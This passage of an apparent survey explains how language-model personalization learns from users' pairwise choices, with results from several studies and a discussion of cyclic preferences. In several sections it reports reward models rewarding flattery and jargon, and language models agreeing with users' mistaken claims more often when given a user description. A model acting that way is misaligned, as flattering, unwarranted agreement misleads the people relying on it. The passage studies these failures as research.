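2. It finds the suggestion that could beat the first by the widest margin under any weights not yet ruled out.
3. It asks the user to choose between the two, unless that margin is already below a set threshold, in which case it returns the first.

The number of questions depends on how quickly the answers rule out weights. The cautious version allows for chance in the user's answers by keeping every set of weights that fits them almost as well as the best one. It has a strong guarantee but is very slow with the published constants. With two features and the settings from the experiments, it can't rule out any weights before the 24th comparison. With the 64 features used in most of the text experiments, it would need about 450 comparisons to start ruling weights out.

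UserAlign assumes every answer is correct. In one test domain, each meal has a position on two scales, spiciness and how plant-based it is. If Marek prefers a hot lentil curry to a mild chicken soup, the method discards all weights on those scales that would give the soup a higher score. Each answer rules out some of the remaining weights, but a careless answer can rule out Marek's true ones. If contradictory answers leave no weights, the method uses those that best fit his answers.

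Pădurean and colleagues tested it with 960 people recruited online. Some played an assigned persona and others followed their own tastes. After a fixed number of comparisons, each participant judged the selected response against the model's default one. These are the shares who preferred the selected response, with pools of 20 meals or 40 images:

| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Random pairs |
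|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, assigned persona | 5 | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Meals, assigned persona | 10 | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Meals, own tastes | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Meals, own tastes | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images, assigned persona | 10 | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| Images, assigned persona | 20 | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Images, own tastes | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images, own tastes | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

A response drawn at random from the pool won only 42% to 47% of the time, so even five random questions helped a lot. Choosing the questions well added about 11 points for meals with an assigned persona. It added less when people followed their own tastes, and for images the difference was smaller than the standard error. The method assumes perfect answers, and people can probably apply a two-sentence persona more consistently than their own taste in pictures.

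Ten comparisons is about half of the 19 that a knockout tournament among 20 suggestions would take. But by then the user may have read a good part of the pool, and gets only one dinner suggestion in return. UserAlign doesn't use these answers for the next question, though Pădurean and colleagues list doing so as a future improvement.

### Learning while the model writes

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) spreads the learning over a user's ordinary requests. For each request, the system writes two responses by reward-guided decoding. It builds the first from the tokens that score best under its current estimate of the user's taste. It builds the second the same way, but adds a bonus for tokens that would make the response informative about that taste, which it measures much as PReF does. The user picks one of the two, and the system retrains a small reward network on all choices so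 far. Once it has enough choices, it stops asking and writes only the first response.

Because T-POP doesn't use other people's data, it needed dozens of comparisons to learn a preference as simple as wanting concise responses. In the experiments, GPT-4o played users who wanted responses that were creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. In the learning curves for concise responses, scores rose steeply over the first 20 choices and peaked between 40 and 60. They then leveled off or fell slightly, which Qu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

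Users who can name their preference can add it to the prompt instead of giving comparisons. GPT-4o judged the resulting responses a better fit than the unmodified model's 88.6% of the time on average, compared with 94.2% for T-POP, which learns from a user's comparisons. For users who wanted concise responses, both methods scored 87.9%. T-POP had a clearer lead in a separate reward model's scores, so it may have followed the preferences more strongly. It should help most with tastes that people can't put into words, but all four preferences tested could be put into words.

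### When every question counts

UserAlign asks its questions before ordinary use begins. In ordinary use, the user relies on the two responses shown for help, and a pair chosen only to be informative may contain two poor answers. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) take into account the poor answers users receive while the system learns their preferences. They simulate a tutoring service with six teaching styles, among them rigorous proofs, worked examples and a concise cheat sheet. Students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the system shows answers in two of the styles, and the student picks one.

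The measure is regret, the amount by which the two displayed answers together fall short of the student's best one:

regret = 2 × (best score) − (first answer's score) − (second answer's score)

If a student's top three styles score 1, 0.8 and 0.5, showing the second and third gives a regret of 0.7. The two styles have to differ, so even the best pair has a regret of 0.2, which leaves an excess regret of 0.5. Puech and colleagues report the share of excess regret that a method removes compared with showing random pairs.

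The CODuel method describes each student with seven weights, one for each style and one for a rating of how well a style suits the question. After each session, it updates a model of the student population, made up of typical students and the spread around them, and uses this as the starting point for the next student. Part of the model is reserved for students unlike any seen so far. This part's share of the model is at least half after 20 students, but the minimum falls to about 6% after 300.

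They tested it on three groups of 350 simulated arrivals. The first group drew on eight new handwritten profiles. The second combined traits such as preferred length and tone, and the third added quirks such as a dislike of numbered lists. These are the percentages of excess regret removed:

| Method | New profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair of styles for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
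| HierTS, which learns the population's average | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Learning each student alone | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best possible weights, known in advance | 85 | 81 | 82 |

For the new profiles, starting from the average was worse than starting from nothing. HierTS learns where the average is but not how widely people vary around it, much as if v in Ana's example were fixed by hand. Puech and colleagues found that the spread was what mattered in CODuel too. Replacing the population with a single type and no spread raised excess regret by 9% to 30% in the three groups, but in the group they used for development, one broad bell curve did as well as a mixture of several types.

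Choosing informative questions made little difference here. CODuel will show a worse pair if the student's choice is likely to help later in the session, but on the development group this lowered regret by only 0.5% compared with always showing the pair that looked best, a difference that could be chance. Removing what CODuel had learned from other students raised excess regret by 29% to 31%. PReF gained much more from choosing its questions, but it wasn't penalized for showing someone two bad answers, and it could compose pairs freely instead of choosing among six styles.

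The benefit to a new student also depends on how many came before. Every student gave 24 answers, but CODuel's excess regret was 14% to 16% below that of learning each student's preferences separately for the first quarter of arrivals, and 27% to 31% below for the last quarter.

Borrowing from other users could do harm if people had nothing in common, so CODuel checks whether it helps. Before each choice, it makes one prediction using the population and one using only the current student's answers, and it relies on the population only if the population predictions have been better over past sessions. In a simulation whose users shared no structure, CODuel's regret stayed within 1% of learning each user alone, but was 13% higher without the check. In a second control, which scrambled the style labels separately for each student, the method did no harm with or without the check.

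A language model simulated all of these students, and its choices also determined the scores used to compute regret. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the same comparisons on behalf of the described students. The model agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. So the simulation follows the written profiles about as well as a person would, but nobody knows how closely real students resemble the profiles.

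### What other users have to reveal

These methods all work better when other users have revealed something relevant. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to state exactly what counts as relevant. The theorem concerns a fixed group of returning users. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, and the system learns both the features and the weights from the users' choices. After every choice, it refits both and favors the responses that now score highest. Regret is how far the top-ranked response's reward falls below that of the user's true favorite, added up over all rounds.

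If the users' weight vectors span the feature directions that can change which response is best, total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Otherwise, it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds for any learner that keeps the probability of each response within a fixed factor of the original model's. When the system learns from a record of past choices instead of live interaction, and the same condition holds, each halving of the expected error takes only a fixed number of extra comparisons.

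A simple test is enough to establish the condition. Take the matrix

G = average over users of λ_u λ_uᵀ

If G is invertible, the weights span every direction and the condition holds. G can be invertible even if users agree on some features. For example, if the features are brevity and warmth, two users with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) give brevity the same weight, but G is still invertible.

The users' weights don't span the two-feature space if everyone weighs the features in the same ratio. Suppose three users have weights (2, 1), (4, 2) and (−2, −1) on brevity and warmth. They differ in how much they care, and one has the opposite taste, but each weighs brevity twice as heavily as warmth. If one response is a unit briefer than another and two units less warm, the two score the same for all three users. Their choices therefore give no information about the direction (1, −2), however many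 they make.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. Preferences must be fixed and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the true features must be among those the system can learn. For every user and prompt, the best response must also beat the second best by at least a fixed margin. This margin is hard to guarantee with text, since changing one word of the best response usually gives another that is almost as good. Kang treats responses that people can't tell apart as one, which helps with trivial rewording but not with drafts that vary gradually in quality.

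Even when total regret is bounded, the bound may be large, so mistakes may continue for a long time. Kang simulated ten users and ten features, with 100 prompts and 100 possible responses per user. In the quickest of three runs, the last wrong recommendation came in round 102,781, after about 10,000 comparisons per user. In the slowest, it came in round 379,720. The system also had to learn the features from scratch, so a new user of an established system would need far fewer comparisons.

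The second half of the theorem also has a problem. Under the same assumptions, Kang proves that any model whose recommendations have substantial regret also predicts the users' choices measurably worse than the true model does. Another result in the paper shows that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition. Together, these results imply that the condition holds whenever the assumptions do, so the case of logarithmic growth could never arise. The three users show why this is plausible. An error in the direction that none of them responds to doesn't change their scores, so it can't worsen their recommendations.

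It can for someone new, such as a fourth user with weights (1, −2), who likes brevity and dislikes warmth twice as much. This user would score the two responses that all three earlier users scored equally five points apart. Kang's theorem doesn't cover newcomers. A system that learned its features from the first three users and then froze them would have only one usable feature, which combines brevity and warmth in the ratio two to one. The fourth user's taste would lie outside the span of that feature, like Marek's liking for cited sources.

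## Why can a model fit a person's choices and misread what they want?

A model can predict every choice in a person's log and still be wrong about the reasons. This can happen even when the choices are perfectly consistent. (A later section covers choices with no stable preference behind them.) Suppose Marek has compared 40 pairs of responses, and in every pair the shorter response was also the plainer one, with fewer technical terms. He nearly always picked it. If both features use the same scale, the two responses in a pair differ by (t, t), where t is the size of the gap, and their scores differ by

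λ_1·t + λ_2·t = (λ_1 + λ_2)·t

Here λ_1 is his weight on brevity and λ_2 his weight on plainness. His choices determine only the sum of the two. If the sum is 2, all of these weights fit the log equally well:

| Weights on brevity and plainness | Chance he picks a response one unit briefer and one unit plainer | Chance he picks a response one unit briefer and one unit less plain |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 88% | 98% |
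| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

The last column concerns a pair that trades one feature against the other, such as 40 words of jargon against 200 words of plain English. Another thousand comparisons of the old kind would not narrow the range of predictions for this pair. The fitted weights would be equal, as they were for brevity and prose in an earlier example, so the model would predict 50%, but that figure comes from the Gaussian prior rather than from Marek's choices. As an earlier section explained, some pairs are undetermined because no chain of past choices links the two responses, but this pair is undetermined even though the model scores both.

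### Features that usually go together

In real logs, two features rarely match perfectly, but they are often correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, work out what that does to the evidence. If the feature differences follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, the share of pairs that trade one feature against the other is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

When one response is better on both features, any two positive weights predict the same winner. If the features have a correlation of 0.9, only 14% of pairs involve a trade-off. A user with 20 comparisons would have about three such pairs, and one careless choice among them could change which feature gets the larger weight.

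They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses for truthfulness and for how well they follow instructions. A simulated user chose by a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. The researchers built training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two ratings, and trained a reward model on the texts and choices without showing it the ratings. They then tested each model on new pairs of the same kind and on pairs that all involved a trade-off:

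| Correlation in training | Share of trade-off pairs, by the formula | Accuracy on the same kind of pairs | Accuracy on trade-off pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Even without correlation, accuracy is lower on trade-off pairs than on familiar pairs. As the correlation rises, accuracy drops by 6.7 points on trade-off pairs but by only 1.7 on familiar ones. Most tests of personalized models use held-out pairs from the same log, so they would miss most of this failure. The failure can arise in ordinary data, since the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the error causal misidentification, meaning that the model attributes a person's choices to a feature that merely accompanies the one the person cares about.

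### What a conversation was worth

Comparisons also don't show whether a person liked the responses to one prompt more than the responses to another. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, and it can differ for every prompt because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Suppose a model scores Marek's two necklace responses 3 and 1, and two responses about his bad back −5 and −7. Scores of 13 and 11 for the second pair would fit his choices just as well. He may have found both answers about his back useless and picked the less useless one, or he may have found both excellent.

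A weighted sum of features doesn't solve this, even though it puts every response on one scale. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as whether the topic is health, is the same for both responses, so it cancels in every comparison and any weight on it fits his choices equally well. Adding up the scores of all the responses in a conversation therefore doesn't measure how much he valued the conversation. This is harmless when a system only has to pick the best of several drafts, but it matters if the system also decides which subjects to suggest or whether to keep him talking.

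### When users write their own prompts

A prompt can also change which response is better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in a story. Comparisons can reveal such differences if the log covers enough combinations of prompt and purpose, but it often doesn't when people write their own prompts.

Suppose Marek asks about gifts when he is in a hurry and about his health when he has a free evening. He picks short responses when he is hurried and long ones when he has time. A system trained only on his prompts and choices will infer that he likes long answers about health. When he asks a hurried question about his back, it will give him a long answer. Statisticians would call his hurry a confounder, because it affects both what he asks and what he picks. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about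 niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do.

To measure the effect, they used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The two groups wrote very different prompts, since those judging harm tried to provoke bad behavior. Other researchers had added artificial labels showing which response each group would have chosen on the other group's prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the prompt matched the annotator's objective. They compared a simple model, which received the objective as an extra input, with one designed to resist confounding:

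| Training prompts that match the objective | Simple model, matched prompts | Simple model, mismatched prompts | Resistant model, matched prompts | Resistant model, mismatched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

The resistant model has a separate output for each objective. A second network predicts the annotator's objective from the model's internal representation of the text, and training penalizes representations that make this prediction easy. This helps only if some training prompts are mismatched. Otherwise, the resistant model does no better than the simple one on mismatched prompts, and both perform close to chance. No design can recover what someone would choose in a situation that never appears in the data without assuming the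 answer.

The researchers also gave both models an advantage by telling them each annotator's objective. Real systems lack this information because nobody records details such as whether Marek was in a hurry.

### Comparisons that separate the reasons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose varying the responses on purpose instead of relying on whatever pairs come up. A system could write two responses to Marek's question that are equally plain but differ in length, so his pick would be evidence about length alone. They also suggest assigning prompts to people at random, asking people for short reasons, and asking questions where the model's predictions are least certain. They outline this approach as a direction for research and do not test it.

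PReF's rule for choosing questions, described earlier, would favor a pair in which one response is briefer and the other is plainer, because its uncertainty about such a pair doesn't shrink as long as brevity and plainness vary together in the pairs the user has already judged. But the rule works only if the system represents brevity and plainness as separate features. A network trained on data in which they always coincide may learn a single feature that mixes them, and then it can't represent the tradeoff the user needs to be asked about.

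Some evidence suggests that asking people to explain their choices helps. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested a method that uses people's stated reasons to separate the features that matter from those that just happen to occur with them. The method kept improving between 200 and 2,000 comparisons, while ordinary methods improved only slightly because the extra data reinforced their reliance on the wrong features. The tests involved picking and placing objects, where reasons are fairly easy to state. People may find it harder to say why they liked one paragraph more than another.

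### Length, format and flattery

Reward models trained on real choices learn features that accompany quality. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* using pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to tone the feature down, so both responses in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

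Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, chose differently from the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. On average, more of a feature such as jargon or flattery correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models' choices differed most from people's on jargon and vagueness, where they differed more than half the time. Both the models and people strongly favored lists. In the training data, when only one of two responses was a list, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. The models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but frequently on different pairs.

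Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models further on pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell to 32.5% overall, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. It rose because the models had not favored either feature too strongly before, so the training overcorrected them.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not have solved the problem. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can come to give weight to an irrelevant feature. The feature may predict the winner directly, as when chosen responses happen to be longer, or it may be correlated with a feature that matters. Both depend on how the pairs were produced, so they persist even with unlimited data from the same source. The paper's remedy is to add ties, which are pairs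 of responses equal in substance but different in style, with each response winning half the time. As with Ana and Marek's opposite picks, the loss is smallest when both responses score the same, so training pushes the weight on style toward zero. The ties on which the model's scores differ most have the largest effect, so a few well-chosen ties can be as effective as many.

These remedies suit a global reward model better than a personalized one. Moya and colleagues assume that preferences depend only on substance, and Bharadwaj and colleagues take the majority's judgment as the standard. But length is part of what Ana and Marek want, and they differ on it. Training on a tie between a long and a short response would teach the model to ignore length. *DynaCF* (2026) points out that many existing remedies rely on a predefined list of shortcut features. A personalized model would need a different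 list for each user, and drawing it up requires knowing the user's reasons.

### When the choice works against the chooser

Even if a system identifies Marek's reasons correctly, giving him what he picks may not be good for him. He chooses between responses before he can find out whether their advice works. He may also pick a response because it agrees with him.

People favor validating responses less than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often people chose the more validating of two responses, minus how often they chose the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of it came from cases in which the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made a mistaken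 moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the way researchers collect choices seems to matter a great deal.

Information about the user can also make a model more likely to agree with them when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models questions designed to invite agreement. Placing a one-paragraph description of the user before the question raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average, with a range of 0.3 to 21.4 points. A description of somebody else made little difference. However, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found no systematic increase on exam questions with known answers. For eight of nine models, personal information caused no statistically significant increase in agreement with users'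 mistaken beliefs about philosophy. The risk may be greater where there is no clear right answer. Neither experiment used descriptions inferred from pairwise comparisons.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe the wider problem as pairs of benefits and risks. A model that is more useful to someone may also make that person dependent on it. One that respects a user's values may reinforce the user's biases, and one that seems to understand people may lead them to form unhealthy attachments. In each pair, both effects come from fitting the person well. Kirk and colleagues explicitly do not claim that personalized alignment leads to outcomes that users would endorse on reflection, particularly when a system infers preferences from behavior instead of asking. They draw their list from earlier research on language models,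 social media and recommender systems, and don't estimate how likely or serious each risk is.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured one kind of cost. They started from a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better response in areas such as safety and reasoning. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's choices and ran the test again. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on all users' choices together. These are the accuracies:

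| Reward model | User's own choices | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, before fine-tuning | 65% | 92% | 84% |
| TL;DR, one model per user | 65% | 93% | 84% |
| TL;DR, one model for all | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| PersonalLLM, before fine-tuning | 62% | 92% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM, one model per user | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| PersonalLLM, one model for all | 73% | 83% | 75% |
| P-SOUPS, before fine-tuning | 51% | 92% | 84% |
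| P-SOUPS, one model per user | 66% | 82% | 77% |
| P-SOUPS, one model for all | 49% | 70% | 58% |

P-SOUPS consists of simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Learning those preferences lowered the personalized models' scores by 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. Dong and colleagues describe a "personalization tax" of up to 20%, but the personalized models lost that much only on ordinary chat, where their score fell from 96% to 76%.

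Personalization is probably not the main cause, since the models trained on everyone's choices lost more in every case. A likelier explanation is that the new comparisons were about style, so training on them did little to preserve what the model had learned about safety, just as nothing in Marek's log favored one split of the weights over another. In P-SOUPS, the pooled choices also contradicted each other.

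The losses occurred only with simulated users. Models personalized to the real annotators in TL;DR lost nothing, but they didn't get better at predicting those annotators' choices either. The experiment retrained the reward model for each person, so it doesn't show what happens with methods that freeze the shared features and fit only a few weights. A lower score on RewardBench means that the reward model would be a worse guide for a language model, but it doesn't prove that the language model would write something dangerous.

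### The case for respecting the choice anyway

One reply to these worries is that respecting a person's choices is the purpose of personalization. If the user doesn't decide what a good response is, a company and its annotators will. Kirk and colleagues call the usual arrangement a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because developers often rely on feedback from fewer than 100 people who follow the developers' own guidelines. A company that overrides Marek's picks for his own good replaces his judgment with those people's. Kirk and colleagues also cite an argument from the debate about online content that, except for the most harmful and illegal material, users should control what they see, even if others find it offensive.

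The defense has limits, and Kirk and colleagues sketch where several philosophers might set them. A Kantian could support personalization as a form of autonomy, provided it didn't violate other people's dignity. Rawls might accept it as long as it didn't threaten a stable society. Mill's harm principle would permit it unless it harmed others. In practice, Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of limits, as they first did in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). The law rules out some things for everybody, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, for instance on extreme political positions. Users decide the rest, such as style and reading level.

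Suppose Marek asks about his back and picks a short, reassuring response over a longer one that lists the symptoms for which he should see a doctor. If he ignores a serious symptom as a result, the harm falls on him, and Mill's principle allows overruling people only to prevent harm to others. But his choice doesn't show whether he wanted a short answer or wanted to avoid the warning. If short responses usually leave out warnings, his log fits both explanations equally well. A system that stops warning him in the name of his autonomy may be acting on a preference he never had. It could instead offer him two equally short responses, one with the warning and one without, to see which he picks.

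## What happens when a person's choices contradict each other?

A person's choices can contradict each other in two ways. In a reversal, the person sees the same pair of responses twice and picks a different one the second time. In a cycle, they choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. A reversal shows up only if someone repeats a question, but three questions asked once each can reveal a cycle. A reversal is often just variation between answers, while a cycle can come from a rule the person follows every time.

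### Cycles from a consistent rule

Suppose Marek judges responses on brevity, plainness and sources, and picks whichever of two responses is better on at least two of the three. Three responses to one prompt rank as follows:

| Response | Brevity | Plainness | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| b | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| c | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Response a beats b on brevity and sources, b beats c on brevity and plainness, and c beats a on plainness and sources. Marek would make the same three choices tomorrow. Utility theory requires preferences without such cycles, so May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that in many economic situations it can't describe people's preferences even approximately.

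Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce cycles deliberately. The first experiment used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 (gamble e). Each step from a to e raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Participants saw the chances as areas on a disc, not as numbers, so small differences were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighboring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose the better odds.

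Eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates seemed to choose this way in a preliminary session, and Tversky invited them back. Over five weeks, each of them judged every pair 20 times. The majority choices of six of the eight contained cycles. One participant chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but chose a over e in only 15%.

The second experiment asked undergraduates to choose between college applicants, described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen of 36 passed a similar screening. In their choices, 30.7% of the sets of three applicants formed cycles, compared with an expected 19.9% if each person's majority choices followed a ranking. None of the 15 had noticed the cycles. One suspected a mistake on seeing the record, but after Tversky explained the rule, called it a reasonable way to choose.

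### How common true cycles are

Tversky counted a person as preferring a to b if they chose a more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that such majorities can form a cycle even if the person follows a ranking at every moment. They give the example of a professor who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni center, on Wednesdays next to the library and on Fridays next to the coffee shop. Each day she ranks the places by distance, but over a term she chooses the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three.

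This suggests a stricter test. Any ranking of a, b and c agrees with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. If a person always chooses from some ranking, even one that changes from day to day, then

P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2

The professor's total is exactly 2. Marek's total under his two-out-of-three rule is 3, so changing rankings can't explain his choices.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's gambles, six of the eight participants exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and 20 repetitions of each pair. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices, both from the same person, exceeded the limit significantly, whereas chance alone would produce about three.

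The limit is lenient, though. Someone who has a cyclic preference but acts on it only 65% of the time would have a total of 1.95 and pass. The results are good evidence that strong cycles are rare with gambles like these, but weak cycles could easily go undetected.

Some options produce cycles more readily than others. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Anyone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries like these and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after allowing for the possibility that people's rankings vary. However, Birnbaum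 (2010) found that few people's choices fit the kind of rule that Tversky proposed, in which people ignore small differences.

All these participants were choosing between gambles, lotteries or applicants. How often people have cyclic preferences among a language model's responses is unknown.

### Counting cycles

If a person has compared every pair among n responses once, the number of cycles of three is

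C(n, 3) − Σ C(s_i, 2)

where s_i is the number of comparisons that response i won. The first term counts all sets of three responses. In a set that is not a cycle, exactly one response beat the other two, and a response with s_i wins does that in C(s_i, 2) sets. Suppose Ana compares all ten pairs of her five responses, and they win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. The number of cycles is 10 − (6 + 1 + 1) = 2. If they had won 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, there would be none.

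We can learn little about a person from a few cycles. Someone who answers at random produces a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, because two of the eight possible outcomes of the three comparisons are cycles. Someone who has a fixed ranking but gives the wrong answer one time in five still produces a cycle in 16% of sets.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far a person's choices are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers the higher of any two integers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is choosing 0 over 2, there is one cycle. If it is choosing 0 over 101, there are 100 cycles, one for each number in between. In both cases, reversing a single choice restores the ranking.

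Researchers can seldom count cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in language model logs, because so few of the comparisons share a response. PRISM's slider ratings can't contain a cycle, because numbers always form a ranking. The absence of cycles in such data is therefore not evidence that people's preferences have none.

### What a single score does with a cycle

A reward model can't fit a cycle, because that would require r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). Tversky points out that this applies to any model that gives each option its own value, however it calculates that value.

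In the Bradley–Terry model, the three score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. If Marek has made each choice equally often, the loss is smallest when all three differences are zero, so the model predicts 50% for every pair even though his choices are entirely predictable. More data of the same kind would not change this.

With less regular choices, the compromise can also get a person's favorite wrong. The participant of Tversky's described above chose a over c in 70% of trials, c over e in 60% and e over a in 85%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these three pairs gives the following predictions:

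| Pair | Share of trials | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a over c | 70% | 48% |
| c over e | 60% | 38% |
| e over a | 85% | 63% |

The model predicts the less common choice in two of the three pairs. Gamble e won most often overall, so the model gives it the highest score and predicts that the person will choose e over c, although they chose c more often.

Contradictory choices can do the same damage to user weights even when the log contains no cycle. If each of Marek's three responses gets 3 points for ranking first on a quality, 2 for second and 1 for third, the chosen-minus-rejected differences on brevity, plainness and sources are (1, −2, 1), (1, 1, −2) and (−2, 1, 1). The same differences could come from three unrelated prompts with six different responses, which would not form a cycle. The differences would still add up to (0, 0, 0), so every set of weights would get at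 least one of the three choices wrong or tied. With a prior centered on zero, the best-fitting weights are all zero, as if Marek had no preferences about these qualities.

### What the repairs cost

A developer can remove the cycles by deleting as few comparisons as possible. This works well for the person who chose 0 over 101, because deleting that one choice removes all 100 cycles. Deleting any one of Marek's three comparisons would also break his cycle, but the remaining two would give the ranking a, b, c or b, c, a or c, a, b, so an arbitrary deletion would decide which response counts as his favorite. If he had judged each pair many times, the developer could drop the result with the narrowest majority, but that would still ignore what he chose more often than not. Finding the smallest set to delete is also computationally hard in large logs.

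Adding context removes some cycles. Once the student knows which building the professor is teaching in, her choices fit three ordinary rankings. But someone has to record the context, and each ranking is then based on only a third of the choices. Context doesn't help with Marek's two-out-of-three rule, which produces a cycle within a single sitting.

Another option is a general preference model, which scores the two responses together instead of separately:

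P(a over b) = σ(s(a, b)), with s(b, a) = −s(a, b)

Nothing forces the values of s around a cycle to add up to zero. Tversky describes a version that compares the responses one feature at a time:

s(a, b) = φ_1(a_1 − b_1) + … + φ_J(a_J − b_J)

Here a_1 is response a's value on feature 1, and each φ converts a difference on one feature into an advantage or disadvantage. If every φ multiplies the difference by a weight, the model is a weighted sum and there are no cycles. If every φ returns +1 for any lead and −1 for any deficit, the model is Marek's rule. A φ that returns zero for small differences describes the participants who ignored a 1/24 change in the odds. Tversky proved that with three or more features, multiplying by a weight is the only form that rules out cycles among all possible options. Even a person for whom large differences matter slightly less than proportionally will have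 a cycle among some possible options.

The extra freedom makes a general preference model harder to use. To choose among eight drafts, a reward model computes eight scores, but a general preference model may have to compare 28 pairs. There may also be no draft that beats all the others. If Marek's three responses are the only candidates, he would have preferred another to whichever one the system shows him. Fine-tuning also needs a new objective because there is no score to maximize. The model can also fit accidental cycles as readily as real ones, and a person with a firm ranking and a 20% error rate produces accidental cycles in 16% of sets of three. For a log with few comparisons, the ordinary score is probably safer unless there is independent evidence that the person's choices are cyclic.

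### Asking the same question again

Reversals are easier to study, because researchers only have to repeat some questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) did this with responses based on people's own histories. Participants used their ChatGPT accounts to compile a profile and a list of recent queries, and added events from the past month. For each query, a language model wrote one response with access to nine relevant memories and one without. The researchers kept the 15 queries per person where the memories made the biggest difference. Participants then compared the two responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

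Access to the memories did not reliably improve the responses. With ordinary instructions, participants preferred the response that used memories 38.7% of the time and the one that didn't 41.9% of the time. When the model was instructed to use personal information wherever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. The table gives their test–retest agreement, counting a repeat as agreement if they preferred the same response again:

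| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
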